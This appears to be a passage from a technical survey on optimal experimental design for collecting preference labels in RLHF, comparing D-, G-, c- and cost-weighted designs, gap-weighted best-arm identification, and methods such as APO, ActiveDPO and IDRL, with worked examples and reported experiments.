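### Choosing pairs and annotators as labels arrive

Das and colleagues' algorithm, active preference optimization (APO), picks one pair at a time. It keeps a matrix H of the information collected so far, including the Bradley–Terry weights, and requests a label for the pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z over all prompts and responses. This is a greedy version of G-optimality, since the chosen pair has the least certain reward difference. The final policy uses the average of the estimates of θ from every round.

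APO's regret on the worst prompt falls as 1/√T. Its bound grows with the square root of the curvature constant κ, while Mehta and colleagues' bound grows with κ itself. If winning probabilities can reach 99%, κ is about 100, so APO's bound is smaller by a factor of about ten. However, unlike the sequential D-optimal rule, APO does not multiply a candidate's score by p̂(1 − p̂), so it can request labels for pairs whose winner is already obvious.

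Liu and colleagues include this factor and choose the annotator together with the pair. In their model, an annotator prefers the first response with probability p = σ(βθᵀz), where β measures how reliable that person is on the topic. One label then adds β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information matrix. They prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. Suppose the first response is better by three points, so θᵀz = 3. An annotator with β = 2 picks it 99.8% of the time, which confirms that it is better but reveals little about how much better. An annotator with β = 0.8 picks it 92% of the time and provides about five times as much information.

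Liu and colleagues choose the final policy with the same pessimistic rule as Zhu and colleagues. Its regret, averaged over prompts, is at most of order √(d/T) · √(vᵀM⁻¹v), up to logarithmic factors, where v is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses. The D-optimal design does not by itself limit the second factor, because v is not a comparison vector from the pool. Liu and colleagues instead assume that this factor is bounded, as in most work on learning from fixed data.

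They are extra cautious because, in one of their simulations, parameter error fell steadily as D-optimal labels were added, but the regret of the policy that always picks the top-scoring response did not fall.

### Ranking every answer

Mukherjee and colleagues have a different goal. Their algorithm, Dope (for D-optimal preference elicitation), should put all the answers to every question in the right order. Its ranking loss counts the pairs of answers that end up in the wrong order. When people score the answers, the expected loss after n questions is at most

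2 Σ exp(−Δ²n/(8d)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers to the same question and Δ is the gap, the true reward difference within a pair. Errors thus become exponentially rare as labels accumulate, but pairs with small gaps take far longer to sort out. With 100 features and a gap of 0.5, the bound on the chance of misordering a pair drops below 5% after about 11,800 questions.

The bound is weaker when people rank K answers instead of scoring them. Each term becomes exp(−Δ²n/(CK⁴d) + d), which is uninformative until n exceeds CK⁴d²/Δ². Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their design may not be the best for ranking, because it doesn't take the gaps into account even though the bound depends on them. They also tried a version that adapts to feedback as it arrives, and found no benefit when people compare two answers at a time.

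### Designs for DPO, trajectories and neural networks

DPO has no separate reward model, so a design for it must reduce uncertainty about the policy's own parameters. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a D-optimal design for this case. They assume a log-linear policy, in which π(y|x) is proportional to exp(wᵀφ(x, y)) and w holds the weights of the last layer. The log-ratio of the policy's probabilities for two responses is then wᵀz, and DPO's model of a preference label becomes

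P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(β wᵀz − β log[π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x)]),

where β is again the price of departing from the reference policy. This is logistic regression with a known offset. Each label adds β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information about w, and the methods for D-optimal designs carry over.

Kveton and colleagues bound the error in the logit, the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other. This error falls as d/√n, up to logarithmic factors, even when the team can label each prompt only once, if the prompts and responses are diverse enough. A small logit error can still mean a large error in the policy, because the error in the policy's log-odds is the logit error divided by β. With β = 0.1, a logit error of 0.1 makes the policy's odds between two responses wrong by a factor of e, about 2.7.

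In robotics and games, people compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and the learner can only record trajectories that some policy produces. Searching over all policies for the most uncertain comparison is computationally intractable. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) avoid this search by drawing a reward parameter at random and training a policy for that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The draw comes from a normal distribution around θ̂ with covariance proportional to the inverse information matrix. It therefore varies most in the directions with the least information, and the resulting policies tend to explore those directions.

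The practical version first collects pairs of trajectories without labels. Once labelling all of them would raise the determinant of the information matrix by a set factor, a greedy D-optimal rule picks pairs for people to compare. It stops when the chosen pairs give the same determinant as the full batch would. The number of batches grows only as d log T, and people can label each batch in parallel.

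Cumulative regret is at most of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. For a pure-exploration version without batches, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues show that the final policy has regret of order √(κd³/T), a factor of √d worse than APO's. Both results assume a subroutine that finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, object that √κ is typically exponential in the length of θ and that the set of possible trajectories is exponentially large. They instead optimize how often each exploration policy visits each state. This keeps the problem convex and lets them use A-optimality as a criterion too.

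*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) drops the linear reward. It replaces the comparison vector z with g, the difference between the gradients of DPO's implicit reward for the two responses, with respect to the language model's parameters. The algorithm chooses the pair with the largest gᵀV⁻¹g for labelling, where V is the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs already labelled. For a linear reward, g equals z, and the selection rule is the same as APO's without the Bradley–Terry weights.

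The error in a reward difference is at most a constant times √(gᵀV⁻¹g), plus a small remainder. The proof covers very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues argue that the conclusion extends to transformers. Full gradients would be far too large to store, so they use the gradients of a small set of added weights and compress each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They then scale each compressed gradient to norm 1, because the size of a gradient depends on the length of the text.

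### What the experiments measured

Mukherjee and colleagues found large gains for Dope in their own tests, which all measured ranking loss, averaged over 100 runs. The baselines included random questions, APO, and designs based on averaged or clustered answers. On 2,000 questions from the Nectar data set, with five answers each and 100 features, Dope needed 150 rankings to reach the loss that APO, the closest baseline, reached with 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, with two answers each and 36 features, Dope needed 300 rankings to match the loss that the best baselines reached with 1,000. But Mukherjee and colleagues did not train a policy, and they simulated the labels from a linear model fitted to the real data, so the method's assumptions were true by construction.

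Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods, first in a simulation with five features and then on PRISM, where they derived preferences from people's scores. The PRISM test used 5,000 labels, and the features were the 3,072 outputs of the last hidden layer of Gemma-7b-it, Google's language model. They measured the reward model's accuracy on the AlpacaEval benchmark. They also let the reward model choose among the two to four existing responses to each PRISM question and recorded the average human score of its choices. The first two columns of results below come from runs that selected pairs in batches of 50.

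| Method | Parameter error in simulation | Accuracy, AlpacaEval (hard) | Human score, batches of 50 | Human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal pairs and annotators | 1.29 | 90.6% | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| D-optimal annotators, random pairs | 2.11 | 86.8% | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| D-optimal pairs, random annotators | 1.34 | 83.4% | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Unweighted D-optimal pairs, random annotators | 2.11 | 90.1% | 68.76 | 68.73 |
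| APO, random annotators | 1.75 | 77.9% | 66.19 | 66.12 |
| Random | 2.96 | 85.0% | 68.71 | 69.27 |

In the simulation, choosing pairs well more than halved the parameter error. On PRISM, D-optimal pairs with random annotators led to slightly worse choices of response than random sampling, and APO was 2.5 to 3 points worse. The full method beat random sampling by 1.0 and 0.5 points, and most of that gain seems to depend on choosing annotators. The results probably differ partly because the simulation had 200 labels per feature and a known feature map, while the PRISM test had fewer than two labels per feature and a reward that may well not be linear. How well a method chooses among existing responses is a closer measure of policy regret than accuracy is, but it involves no policy training.

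Some experiments did train a policy. Das and colleagues found that a batch version of APO produced a better reward model and a better policy than random sampling with GPT-2 on film reviews, and a better policy with gemma-2b on Anthropic's dialogues. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences generated from the task's built-in reward. Over ten runs, all their variants came close to a policy trained on the true reward, and the one with D-optimal selection reached the highest reward with far fewer comparisons. Schacht and colleagues personalized a text-to-image model with fewer comparisons than random selection needed. In one of their experiments, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user.

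The ActiveDPO paper reports the broadest test of trained language models, covering Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions at length. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the algorithm chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling. Models trained on these pairs generally earned higher average rewards than models trained on pairs chosen at random, by APO, or by APLP, a heuristic based partly on estimated reward differences. On summaries with Llama-2, though, the methods ended with similar average rewards. Lin and colleagues expect selection to matter less for larger models and noisier data.

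Two aspects of the set-up may make ActiveDPO look better than it is. The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so the test measures how well each policy learned that model's preferences. The APO baseline also kept its original responses, whereas ActiveDPO generated new ones in every round, so its lead over APO does not come from selection alone. The comparison with random pairs is less confounded. Lin and colleagues also trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different demonstrations, then gave both the same three sets of preference labels. One set produced the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. A design based only on fixed features, regardless of which model will be trained on the labels, cannot account for such differences.

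### The best case for these designs

D- and G-optimal designs are most attractive when nobody knows how the reward model will be used. A company may train several policies on it, change the mix of prompts next year, or use it to filter data. Any of these uses could depend on a comparison that seemed unimportant when the team bought the labels. A G-optimal design limits this risk by minimizing the largest uncertainty over all comparisons in the pool.

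If answers are numbers with noise of variance one, putting all n labels on pair i estimates its reward difference with variance 1/n. A G-optimal design gives every candidate pair a variance of at most d/n, so this protection increases the variance for any one pair by at most a factor of d. The same limit holds for Bradley–Terry labels if the design is D-optimal with the correct weights. If the team uses the unweighted design instead, and all winning probabilities lie between 5% and 95%, the factor is at most 5.3d.

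With an optimal design and 36 features, the standard error is at most six times as large as it would be if every label went to the one comparison that matters. With 4,096 features it can be 64 times as large, which is a lot of precision to lose if the team already knows which comparison matters. Random sampling has no such limit, because the variance for a pair unlike any other grows with the size of the pool.

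## c-optimality and designs that separate competing policies

A team that already knows which comparison matters can design for it directly. Suppose developers have narrowed their choice to two policies, π₁ and π₂, perhaps the current assistant and a proposed replacement. With a linear reward, the expected reward of a policy is θᵀψ(π), where ψ(π) is the average feature vector of its responses over all prompts. The difference between the two policies is therefore θᵀc, with

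c = ψ(π₁) − ψ(π₂).

The sign of θᵀc shows which policy earns more reward. A c-optimal design minimizes cᵀM⁻¹c, which is n times the variance of the estimate θ̂ᵀc. Developers can calculate c before they buy any labels because it depends only on prompts and responses. The KL penalty in the objective J does not depend on θ either, so including it changes the threshold that θᵀc must pass but not the design.

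### One contest between two policies

In the earlier example with three features and three pairs, the variances of the estimated weights, multiplied by n, were 1/λ₁, 4/λ₂ and 16/λ₃. Suppose π₁ is one unit more accurate than π₂ on average, π₂ is one unit more courteous, and both are equally cautious. Then c = (1, −1, 0), and the variance of the estimated difference, multiplied by n, is 1/λ₁ + 4/λ₂. This reaches its minimum of 9 when one third of the labels go to pair 1, two thirds to pair 2 and none to pair 3. The last column below is for the case where π₁ is truly better by 0.2 points and the team buys 900 labels.

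| Design | Shares | Variance of the difference × n | Chance of choosing the worse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 9 | 2.3% |
| D and G | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 15 | 6.1% |
| A | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 21 | 9.5% |
| E | 1/21, 4/21, 16/21 | 42 | 18% |

The D-optimal design needs 1.7 times as many labels as the c-optimal one to determine equally well which of the two policies is better, and the E-optimal design needs 4.7 times as many. The E-optimal design assigns most of its labels to caution, on which the two policies do not differ.

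For a larger pool, we first write c as a combination of comparison vectors, c = Σᵢ uᵢzᵢ. The sum of the pairs' average answers, weighted by uᵢ, then estimates θᵀc with variance Σᵢ uᵢ²/(nλᵢ). The best shares for a given combination are proportional to |uᵢ| and reduce the variance to (Σᵢ |uᵢ|)²/n. The c-optimal design therefore uses the combination with the smallest Σᵢ |uᵢ|, which a linear program can find. In the example, c = z₁ − 2z₂, so the sum is 3 and the variance is 9/n. Some optimal combination always uses at most d pairs, however large the pool. With Bradley–Terry labels, each |uᵢ| must first be divided by √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), so the best design again depends on the unknown θ.

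This design is efficient because it targets only the current difference between the policies, so it can fail when that difference changes. If further training makes π₁ slightly more cautious and c becomes (1, −1, 0.1), the c-optimal labels contain no information about part of the new difference, and collecting more of them will not help. The D-optimal design would still estimate the new difference with variance 15.5/n. A team that foresaw the change could reach 11.6/n by moving 12% of the labels to pair 3. c-optimality is therefore better suited to a late choice between finished policies than to the start of training, when the candidates are not yet known.

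### Why offline bounds depend on covering the best policy

The same quantity appears in the regret bound for the pessimistic rule, which applies to labels that someone has already collected. The bound multiplies a confidence factor by a coverage term, which Zhu and colleagues write as

√(cᵀM⁻¹c), where c = ψ(π⋆) − φ₀.

Here π⋆ is the best policy and φ₀ is a reference vector that the developers may choose freely. If they set φ₀ to the average features of the reference policy they started from, c is the difference in average features between π⋆ and that policy. A c-optimal design for this c minimizes the bound.

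Only the best policy's direction matters, even though the rule could choose any policy, because the rule scores each policy by its worst case in the confidence set. With high probability, then, no policy's score exceeds its true value. The chosen policy's true value is therefore at least its own score, which is at least the score of π⋆. That score is below the true value of π⋆ by at most twice the width of the confidence interval for θᵀc. If the labels barely cover some other policy, that policy gets a low score and the bound still holds. A rule that picks the highest estimate can choose a policy whose value is overestimated, which is why the proof for G-optimal designs had to limit the uncertainty of every comparison in the pool.

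The reference vector φ₀ matters because preference labels reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second feature, because the first is the same for both. If φ₀ is zero, the uncertainty about the first response's reward is unbounded, but if φ₀ is the second response's feature vector, the coverage term is at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as φ₀.

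They also prove that no method can do much better. For every method, some problem with φ₀ = 0 and a coverage term of at most Λ leads to regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n), provided that d exceeds 6 and there are enough labels. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the positive result to comparisons of whole trajectories and to rewards that need not be linear. They can learn any target policy that the data cover from polynomially many comparisons, and they prove that some such coverage is necessary.

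These results indicate what a good data set contains, but a team can't compute the c-optimal design for π⋆ without knowing π⋆. It could substitute the policy it currently favours, but it is safer to consider every policy that might still be the best.

### Many competitors and unequal gaps

Bandit theorists call this problem best-arm identification, where an arm is one of the available options. *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) describes it geometrically. The values of θ that make a given option the best form a cone, and together the cones fill the space. The learner can stop once the whole confidence set lies inside one cone. The confidence set need not be small in every direction, because uncertainty parallel to a cone's boundary doesn't affect which side of that boundary θ is on.

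An option far below the best one is easy to rule out, even with a poor estimate of the difference. Soare and colleagues therefore divide the variance of each difference by its squared gap. Let cⱼ be the feature difference between the best option and rival j, and let Δⱼ = θᵀcⱼ be the gap. The ideal design minimizes

maxⱼ cⱼᵀM⁻¹cⱼ / Δⱼ².

Soare and colleagues note that this design does not estimate θ uniformly well. It may also sample options that cannot be the best, if they help distinguish the top candidates.

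Adding a third policy to the example shows how the gaps affect the design. The best policy beats the second by 0.2 points, with c₁ = (1, −1, 0) as before, and the third by 2 points, with c₂ = (0, 0, 1). A design that ignores the gaps and minimizes the larger of the two variances puts 64% of the labels on pair 3, because caution is hard to measure. The gap-weighted design puts 1.7% there, because a rough estimate is enough to confirm a 2-point lead. The design that ignores the gaps needs 2.7 times as many labels as the gap-weighted design to identify the best policy with the same confidence.

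Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019) prove in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* that the ratio also gives a lower bound on the number of labels any method needs. With normal noise of variance one, a method that is guaranteed to find the best option with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever θ is, needs on average at least log(1/(2.4δ)) times the minimum of the ratio. For the three policies and δ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 485 labels.

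Their setting fits preference collection well, because the questions asked can differ from the options being chosen between. In their drug discovery example, a laboratory can test compounds that are too dangerous to give to patients and use the results to find the best safe one. Similarly, asking people to compare two responses that no acceptable policy would give can still help to choose between acceptable policies.

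Fiez and colleagues call G-optimal designs "woefully loose" for finding the best option. These designs estimate the value of each option separately, although only differences in value determine which is best. Designs for preference labels already work with differences, so this criticism applies to them only in part, but they still lack the division by the gaps.

But the gaps are unknown, and a design fixed in advance can't adapt to them. Fiez and colleagues construct problems in which any fixed design needs on the order of d/γ answers, while one tailored to the true θ needs on the order of d + 1/γ, for arbitrarily small γ. Their algorithm, RAGE, avoids most of this loss by working in rounds. Each round uses the design that minimizes the largest variance among the estimated differences between surviving options, collects enough answers to reach a target accuracy, and drops every option that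 is clearly behind. The next round's target is twice as strict. RAGE chooses each round's questions before seeing any of that round's answers and fits θ̂ only to those answers, so it also avoids the penalty for adaptively chosen data. The total number of answers matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) presents a later algorithm that also matches it.

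When the gaps stay fixed as labels accumulate, regret falls much faster than 1/√n. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) proves a regret bound of exp(−Ω(n/H)), where H measures the problem's difficulty, and shows that no algorithm can improve on the exponential form. With two policies, the chance of choosing the worse one is at most exp(−nΔ²/(2cᵀM⁻¹c)), which has the same form, with H proportional to the c-optimality criterion cᵀM⁻¹c divided by the squared gap Δ².

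Finding the best policy and keeping regret low are different aims, and the difference matters most when two policies are nearly tied. With the c-optimal design from the first contest, a team would need about 240,000 labels to resolve a gap of 0.01 points with 95% confidence. Choosing by coin toss instead would lose only 0.005 points on average. With 900 labels, the expected loss from a wrong choice is largest, at 0.017 points, when the gap is about 0.075. Smaller gaps matter less, and larger ones rarely lead to a mistake. A gap-weighted design required to identify the best policy would use most of its labels to separate the most closely matched policies, which may reduce regret by almost nothing.

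### Ranking every pair correctly

Zhao and Jun apply gap weighting to the reward model itself. Their goal is to predict the preferred response in every pair of the pool, so they need the correct sign of zᵀθ for each comparison vector z. They point out that a confidence interval for zᵀθ has a location as well as a width. A wide interval that lies entirely above zero settles the matter, while a narrow one that contains zero does not. D- and G-optimal designs look only at widths. Zhao and Jun's design minimizes

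max_z zᵀM(λ, θ)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)²,

where M(λ, θ) includes the Bradley–Terry weights. Soare and colleagues compare each option with the best one, whereas this design compares each reward difference with zero.

Since θ is unknown, the algorithm again works in rounds. It first estimates θ from a warm-up with a G-optimal design. In each round, it computes a design for the pairs whose winner is still in doubt, collects labels, and removes the pairs whose estimated difference is large enough. At the end, it requests a fresh label for every question it has asked, because the confidence bound holds only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used in the final fit. This doubles the number of labels from the main rounds.

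Ignoring logarithms and constants, the leading term in the number of labels is at most 2.6 times the corresponding term in a lower bound for all methods, provided no winning probability exceeds 95%. The other terms can be far larger. With 100 features, the formula for the warm-up alone gives more than 100 million labels, whereas Zhao and Jun's practical version uses five warm-up labels per feature.

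They also propose a greedy rule that needs no design. It labels the pair with the largest value of

D(z) − |zᵀθ̂|,

where D(z) is half the width of the confidence interval. This is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. Take three pairs with estimated differences of 2 ± 1.5, 0.1 ± 0.4 and 0.05 ± 0.2. A rule based on width alone picks the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, a common heuristic that picks the smallest estimated difference, chooses the third. The greedy rule chooses the second, which has 0.3 still to resolve against 0.15 for the third.

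Zhao and Jun prove that the advantage can be large. In their example, each of d pairs measures its own feature, and the reward difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is ε. A rule that always labels the most uncertain pair spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many labels as the last one requires, for a total of order d/ε². The greedy rule stops labelling a pair once its sign is clear, so it requires only d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

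This example is as favourable to the greedy rule as possible, because only one pair is hard. If every difference were 0.1, both rules would need on the order of 10,000 labels. The whole saving also comes from a pair with little at stake. If the 100 pairs belong to 100 equally common prompts, getting the hard pair wrong adds only 0.001 points to the average regret. Both rules settle the other 99 pairs after on the order of d labels.

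Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using fixed features from a small Gemma 2 model and adding labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random choice, uncertainty sampling, selective sampling, APO and D-optimal selection. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. This pattern fits the greedy formula, whose two terms resemble the criteria of these two methods.

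A second test came closer to measuring regret. For each of 1,000 new prompts, the reward model chose the best of eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two larger reward models scored its choices. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at all three labelling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller leads, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun reported each lead as a percentage of the alternative's gain over picking a response at random, so a small absolute improvement can look large if the alternative gained little.

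Zhao and Jun tested the full design only on synthetic data, with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones in 15 dimensions. After both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the design had separated more estimated differences from zero than any of the five alternatives. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest. All the hard pairs shared one direction apart from the direction of θ, and uncertainty sampling concentrated its labels there. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on any of the resulting reward models, and they leave open how a better ranking affects the final policy.

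### Is regret the wrong target?

Zhao and Jun object to judging a reward model by regret for two reasons. First, earlier papers measured regret on the worst prompt and proved only worst-case rates, which do not reflect how easy a particular pool is. Second, a model that always identifies the best response has zero regret even if it confuses the second-best with the third, but they argue that alignment needs a model that grades all responses.

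Their first point is a fair criticism of those papers but not of regret itself, since other researchers average regret over prompts and the exponential bounds above depend on the particular problem. The second point holds for a policy that always picks the top-scoring response. It is less convincing for the policies that RLHF trains, because the KL penalty makes them spread probability over several responses, so mistakes further down the ranking also affect regret measured by J.

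For example, suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference policy. The reward model gets the best response right but swaps the rewards of the other two. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the worst response a probability of 24% instead of 9%, and its regret is 0.155. With β = 0.1, nearly all the probability goes to the best response whether the policy is trained on the true rewards or the swapped ones, and the regret is about 0.00005. So errors in the lower ranks have little effect on regret only to the extent that the policy rarely uses those responses.

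A correct ranking leaves out the size of reward differences. A reward model that doubles every difference ranks all pairs correctly, but the policy it trains departs from the reference policy as though β were half as large. Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model with perfect accuracy can also train a policy very slowly. Ranking is still a sensible target if a team expects to filter data with the reward model or use it on responses from future models. For one policy with a known β, regret in J is closer to what the team wants.

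### Information-directed reward learning

Another approach is to generate plausible policies and choose questions that distinguish them. Lindner and colleagues do this with information-directed reward learning (IDRL), which keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the current distribution and train a policy for each. Every resulting policy is optimal for some reward that is still plausible. (This way of drawing candidates is called Thompson sampling.)
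2. Among these candidates, find the two whose difference in expected reward is most uncertain, as measured by entropy.
3. Out of all available questions, ask the one with the largest expected information gain about that difference.
4. Update the distribution with the answer.

After using all its questions, IDRL trains the final policy on the mean of its distribution over rewards. In the robot example, the robot can ask people to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and corn. Both sensible routes collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so those two ratings wouldn't help it choose between the routes. IDRL therefore asks only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

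Lindner and colleagues first considered asking which policy is best. They rejected this because a distribution over all policies is generally intractable, and because it matters little which of two nearly equal policies is better. Asking about the difference in expected reward between two policies at least partly avoids the second problem, because there is little uncertainty to remove when that difference is surely very small.

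If the distribution over rewards is normal, steps 2 and 3 become a sequential form of c-optimality. Entropy then rises with variance, so the largest entropy means the largest variance, and the largest information gain means the smallest remaining variance. Let Σ be the current covariance of θ and c the feature difference between the two selected policies. The uncertainty about the contest is cᵀΣc. A question with comparison vector z and unit noise lowers it by

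(cᵀΣz)² / (1 + zᵀΣz).

In the three-feature example, with c = (1, −1, 0) and a prior variance of one for each weight, a first question about pair 1 would lower the variance by 0.5, one about pair 2 would lower it by 0.2, and one about pair 3 would not change it. IDRL therefore asks about pair 1 first and pair 2 next. If c stayed the same, the shares of questions would approach the c-optimal 1/3, 2/3 and 0. But c changes as answers rule out some rewards and new candidates replace old ones. Lindner and colleagues describe IDRL as an adaptive version of RAGE that finds its surviving options by Thompson sampling instead of by eliminating those clearly behind.

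Step 2 prioritizes pairs of candidates only by how uncertain their difference is, so a pair separated by 5 ± 1 points comes before a pair separated by 0 ± 0.5, although only the second pair's order is in doubt. Thompson sampling makes such cases less common but doesn't eliminate them, since a policy that is five points behind will rarely be optimal for a plausible reward.

### Better policies without a better reward model

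The clearest results come from two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", which had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of behaviour. The reward was linear in 39 features, and the learner could ask only 20 questions. Lindner and colleagues measured the regret of the policy trained afterwards.

| Method | Regret, Swimmer-Corridor | Regret, Ant-Corridor |
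|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions to learn about the whole reward did slightly worse than choosing them at random. IDRL's first questions were about clips near the start of the corridor, and its later ones were about clips further along as the learned policy travelled further. The other methods used questions on places that did not yet affect the policy.

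IDRL found better policies without a clearly more accurate reward model. In the corridor, its estimate of the reward weights was not necessarily closer to the truth than its rivals' estimates. In three small test environments, its policies had lower regret even though its average error over all states was usually larger. These experiments give direct evidence that the best questions for reducing parameter error can differ from the best questions for reducing policy regret. In a simple driving simulator, however, IDRL was only slightly better than choosing questions by information gain on the reward.

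The results were weaker when Lindner and colleagues replaced the linear model with a neural network and learned from 1,400 simulated comparisons of clips. They used the Bradley–Terry model and approximated the distribution over the last layer's weights as normal. Averaged over eight standard robot tasks, IDRL learned good policies faster than uniform sampling or information gain on the reward. It was clearly better on some tasks, such as Hopper, about equal on others, and worse than uniform sampling on a few, including HalfCheetah, the only task on which they had tuned its settings. Part of this variation may arise because IDRL could also ask about clips from its candidate policies, which the other methods did not have. Removing these clips usually made IDRL worse, but improved it on one task.

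IDRL also needs much more compute, because it has to train the candidate policies. A run on the Swimmer-Corridor took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the other methods, and a neural-network run on one graphics processor took about 80 hours, compared with 20. Updating the candidates only once halved the time for the swimmer but tripled its regret. For language models, every candidate would require another round of policy training, unless the team approximated the candidates, for instance by reweighting responses it had already generated. The extra compute is much easier to justify when labels are expensive, as when a physician has to supply each one.

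Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward model trained this way may not transfer well to other environments. In the food example, the robot never learns how much people like pears. If someone later opens a path to the pear, the robot can't use the reward model to decide whether to take it. Lindner and colleagues suggest choosing questions that lead to good policies across a distribution of environments. For a language model, that would mean including future mixes of prompts and future policies when choosing c, which brings the design closer to G-optimality.

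### Comparing the candidates directly

IDRL can use any available query to compare its two candidate policies. A simpler method is to run both policies and have a rater compare the results. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this in an environment whose dynamics are also unknown. Its algorithm, PSPL, draws two hypotheses, each covering both the reward and the dynamics. It computes the best policy for each hypothesis and runs each policy once. A rater then says which trajectory is better, and PSPL updates its distributions over rewards and dynamics.

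PSPL does not optimize its choice of questions. Its questions still tend to concern differences that matter, because two hypotheses lead to different trajectories mainly when they imply different behaviour. But two long trajectories may differ in many ways at once, so a single label can be less informative than the answer to a well-chosen question about one part of them.

The algorithm starts from an existing set of comparisons and models the rater's competence with two parameters, one for how consistently the rater chooses the trajectory they value more and one for how close their values are to the true reward. After K new comparisons, the regret is at most of order √(S²AH³/K), up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and trajectories of H steps. The bound also shrinks exponentially as the initial data set grows and the rater's competence approaches an expert's.

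That last part is hard to accept as stated, because the formula has no term for how well the initial comparisons cover the best policy. Taken literally, the formula implies that 1,000 comparisons from a near-perfect rater would make regret negligible in an environment of almost any realistic size. The lower bounds of Zhan and colleagues show that initial data alone cannot make regret negligible if the data do not cover the best policy.

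In two small control tasks, RiverSwim and MountainCar, PSPL had lower regret than two earlier algorithms, and better raters and more initial data reduced it further. One of the earlier algorithms could not use the initial data, so that comparison favours PSPL. On Pick-a-Pic, a data set of human preferences between generated images, PSPL produced images with higher final reward than the other algorithm did. These tests used an approximate version of PSPL that refits the model to randomly thinned data instead of drawing from the exact distribution, which has no closed form.

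*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related method for learners that cannot act in the real environment. The method keeps every policy that could still be close to the best, finds the two most exploratory ones, and simulates both in a learned model of the environment. People then compare the simulated trajectories. Reducing the part of the regret due to reward errors to ε takes on the order of κ²d/ε² comparisons, where κ is the curvature constant from the Bradley–Terry model. This matches the rate for a known environment, but errors in the simulation add a loss that more preference labels cannot remove.

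## Weighting reward errors by their cost to the policy

A c-optimal design can separate finished policies, but there are none during RLHF training, because every change in the estimated reward slightly changes the trained policy. Liu and colleagues describe active learning for RLHF as a search for comparisons that make the estimated reward more accurate, but accuracy in some directions of θ helps the policy far more than accuracy in others. If the training objective is smooth, a single matrix can represent how much accuracy in each direction helps.

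### From squared errors to a trace

Let V(θ̂) be the true value of the policy that training produces from the estimate θ̂. This value peaks when θ̂ equals the true θ. The slope at the peak is zero, so a small error e = θ̂ − θ lowers the value only in proportion to its square:

regret ≈ eᵀWe.

The cost matrix W is minus half the matrix of second derivatives of V at θ. For a direction v of length one, vᵀWv is the regret that one squared unit of error along v causes. After n labels, the average of eeᵀ is about M⁻¹/n, where M includes the Bradley–Terry weights. Because eᵀWe equals tr(W eeᵀ), averaging over the possible labels gives

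expected regret ≈ tr(W M⁻¹)/n.

The weighted trace criterion is tr(W M⁻¹), and the best design minimizes it. Two earlier criteria are special cases of it. Regret falls as 1/n here, faster than the 1/√n in the bounds for G-optimal designs, because halving the error near a smooth peak reduces regret to a quarter.

| Cost matrix W | What the design minimizes |
|---|---|
| Identity | tr M⁻¹, which is A-optimality |
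| ccᵀ | cᵀM⁻¹c, which is c-optimality |
| Average of zzᵀ over a set of comparisons | the average variance of the predicted reward differences in that set |

The D-optimal design minimizes the weighted trace when W is that design's own information matrix, so D-optimality does not correspond to one fixed W. It is the right design if errors harm the policy most in the directions where the pool's comparisons give most information. In the example with three features and three pairs, a squared error in the weight on accuracy would have to harm the policy 4 times as much as the same error in the weight on courtesy, and 16 times as much as the same error in the weight on caution.

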